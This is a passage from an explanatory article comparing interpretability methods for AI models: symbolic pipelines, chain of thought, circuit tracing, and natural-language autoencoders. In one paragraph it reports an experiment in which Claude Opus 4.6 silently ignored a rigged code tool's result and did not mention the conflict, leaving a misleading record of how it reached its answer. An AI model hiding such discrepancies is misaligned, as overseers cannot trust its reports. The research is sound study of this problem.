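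Yang, Xiong and colleagues extended the method to pictures in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), using Google's Gemma-3-4B. They investigated why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. Their graph suggests that features for hands in general strongly activated "five" and outweighed the visual evidence for six. A pipeline's trace would show only that the parser had output five fingers. They also suppressed features for Mars and activated features for Earth while the model processed a picture of Mars. The output changed to Earth, which is good evidence that those features help cause the answer.

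These explanations take a lot of computation and manual work. Training the extra components for this fairly small model took about 60 hours on eight high-end processors. Each graph for a simple question took 20 minutes, and working out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to took another 20 processor-hours. Experts then had to group the features by hand.

The graphs also have gaps. In a small language model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by adding the missing activity back as "error nodes", which affect other parts of the graph but are themselves unexplained. When they traced a disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The method also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier words to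 use. When asked in which of three years the Second World War ended, the model chose the option with 1945. The graph showed that the model had marked this option as correct, but not how it had identified it.

Even a simplified graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. People who could see just eight weights in a price model did worse than people who saw none.

A newer method puts a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal state and another to reconstruct that state from the description alone. The descriptions are easy to read and often get the theme right, but they also contain invented details.

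Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether this method and two others that read internal activity help to predict behaviour. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, and it did no better with any of the three tools than when it read the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but the written descriptions explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The researchers did not test circuit graphs, which are designed to show such links.

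The table applies the four tests of inspectability to all three methods.

| Test | Pipeline | Chain of thought | Circuits and replacement models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person trace the answer? | Yes, from the symbols onwards | Only where the answer depends on the text | Partly, for one input at a time |
| Do the names mean what they suggest? | Not always; labelled pictures can check this | The words are familiar, but may not describe what the network detected | People name the features from examples, often too coarsely |
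| Does everything pass through the visible part? | Yes, but numbers can carry more than their names express | No, the network can still use the whole input | No, but error nodes show some of what is missing |
| Can people use it? | They can change a symbol and rerun the rules | They can edit a step, but the answer may not change | Experts can, with hours of computing |

A graph with large error nodes is visibly incomplete. This is an advantage over symbols, because a symbol that leaks information looks the same as one that does not.

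### Using the methods together

Marra and colleagues suggest using circuits or replacement models to study the neural part of a pipeline. The task is smaller in a pipeline because the resulting graph has to explain only one symbol, and the rules explain the rest. The inference layer can also show which symbol most influenced the answer and so is worth tracing. The reduction in work would be greatest for a small parser built for one task. If the parser is a large vision-language model, tracing a single symbol could be about as hard as tracing that model's answer to any other question.

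Another combination is a general model that calls a symbolic solver or runs code, as leading models now often do. This can look like a pipeline even when the answer doesn't come from the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Verbal descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the problem. A circuit graph supported this by showing that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92" that came from the tool.

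Claude's answer was right, but the visible record was misleading about where it came from. If the tool had worked, both routes would have led to 491, and readers couldn't have told from the record which one the model had used. The pipeline's guarantee holds only if ordinary code takes the answer from the solver. Faithful CoT, an earlier method that Young describes, does this by translating a question into a program and running it. The steps then produce the answer, but the translation can still be unfaithful, and many open-ended questions have no workable translation.

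Yang, who proposed the check on refunds, argued in September 2026 for building symbolic parts into large models as checkpoints. At a checkpoint, the model's state must be readable without extra tools, and changing it must change what follows. Circuit tools usually explain an output after it exists, and the most powerful ones require too much computation to run inside a deployed model. A checkpoint would let a person or program intervene earlier. Yang wants several of them, because one readable layer, as in a concept bottleneck model, shows only one stage of a long computation. The rest of the network would stay opaque, because networks store far more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap, and making every part readable would sacrifice most of that capacity.

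NLProlog, for example, builds a proof from steps with named predicates, using a neural network to score how similar the predicates are. A reader can check or change each step but can't see why the network scored two predicates as similar.

Yang's case against chains of thought depends partly on treating the production of each token as a separate computation, so that written steps count as outputs and cannot be checkpoints. If the whole response counts as one computation, the steps in Xin's puzzle come close to being checkpoints, since people can read them and changes to them nearly always carry through in the largest models. However, there is no guarantee that changes will also carry through on the next task.

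A checkpoint's readable name doesn't guarantee its meaning either. A parser that labels pedestrians as red lights would pass the wrong symbol through every later checkpoint. Yang reports no experiments and acknowledges that nobody has a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a general model's abilities. The Cyc project began building one in the 1980s but paused in recent years.

### Why did the system say there was a red light?

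Suppose a car stops at a crossing where a woman is walking, and an investigator wants to know why. The pipeline's record shows that the parser gave red_light a probability of 0.9 and that the traffic rule then stopped the car. The investigator can set red_light to false and confirm that the car would have driven on. The record and this test explain only what happened after the parser produced the symbol.

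A model that writes out its reasoning might write "the top lamp of the signal ahead is lit". This sentence addresses the question, and an investigator can check it against the picture. It is false if there is no signal in view. Even if it is true, it may have played no part in the model's answer.

A circuit graph of the parser could show that the feature for walking people contributed far more to red_light than the feature for lit lamps. It could also take a day to compute and lead only to an error node, which would explain nothing. If the graph does trace red_light to the woman, the investigator can check by painting her out of the picture and running the parser again.
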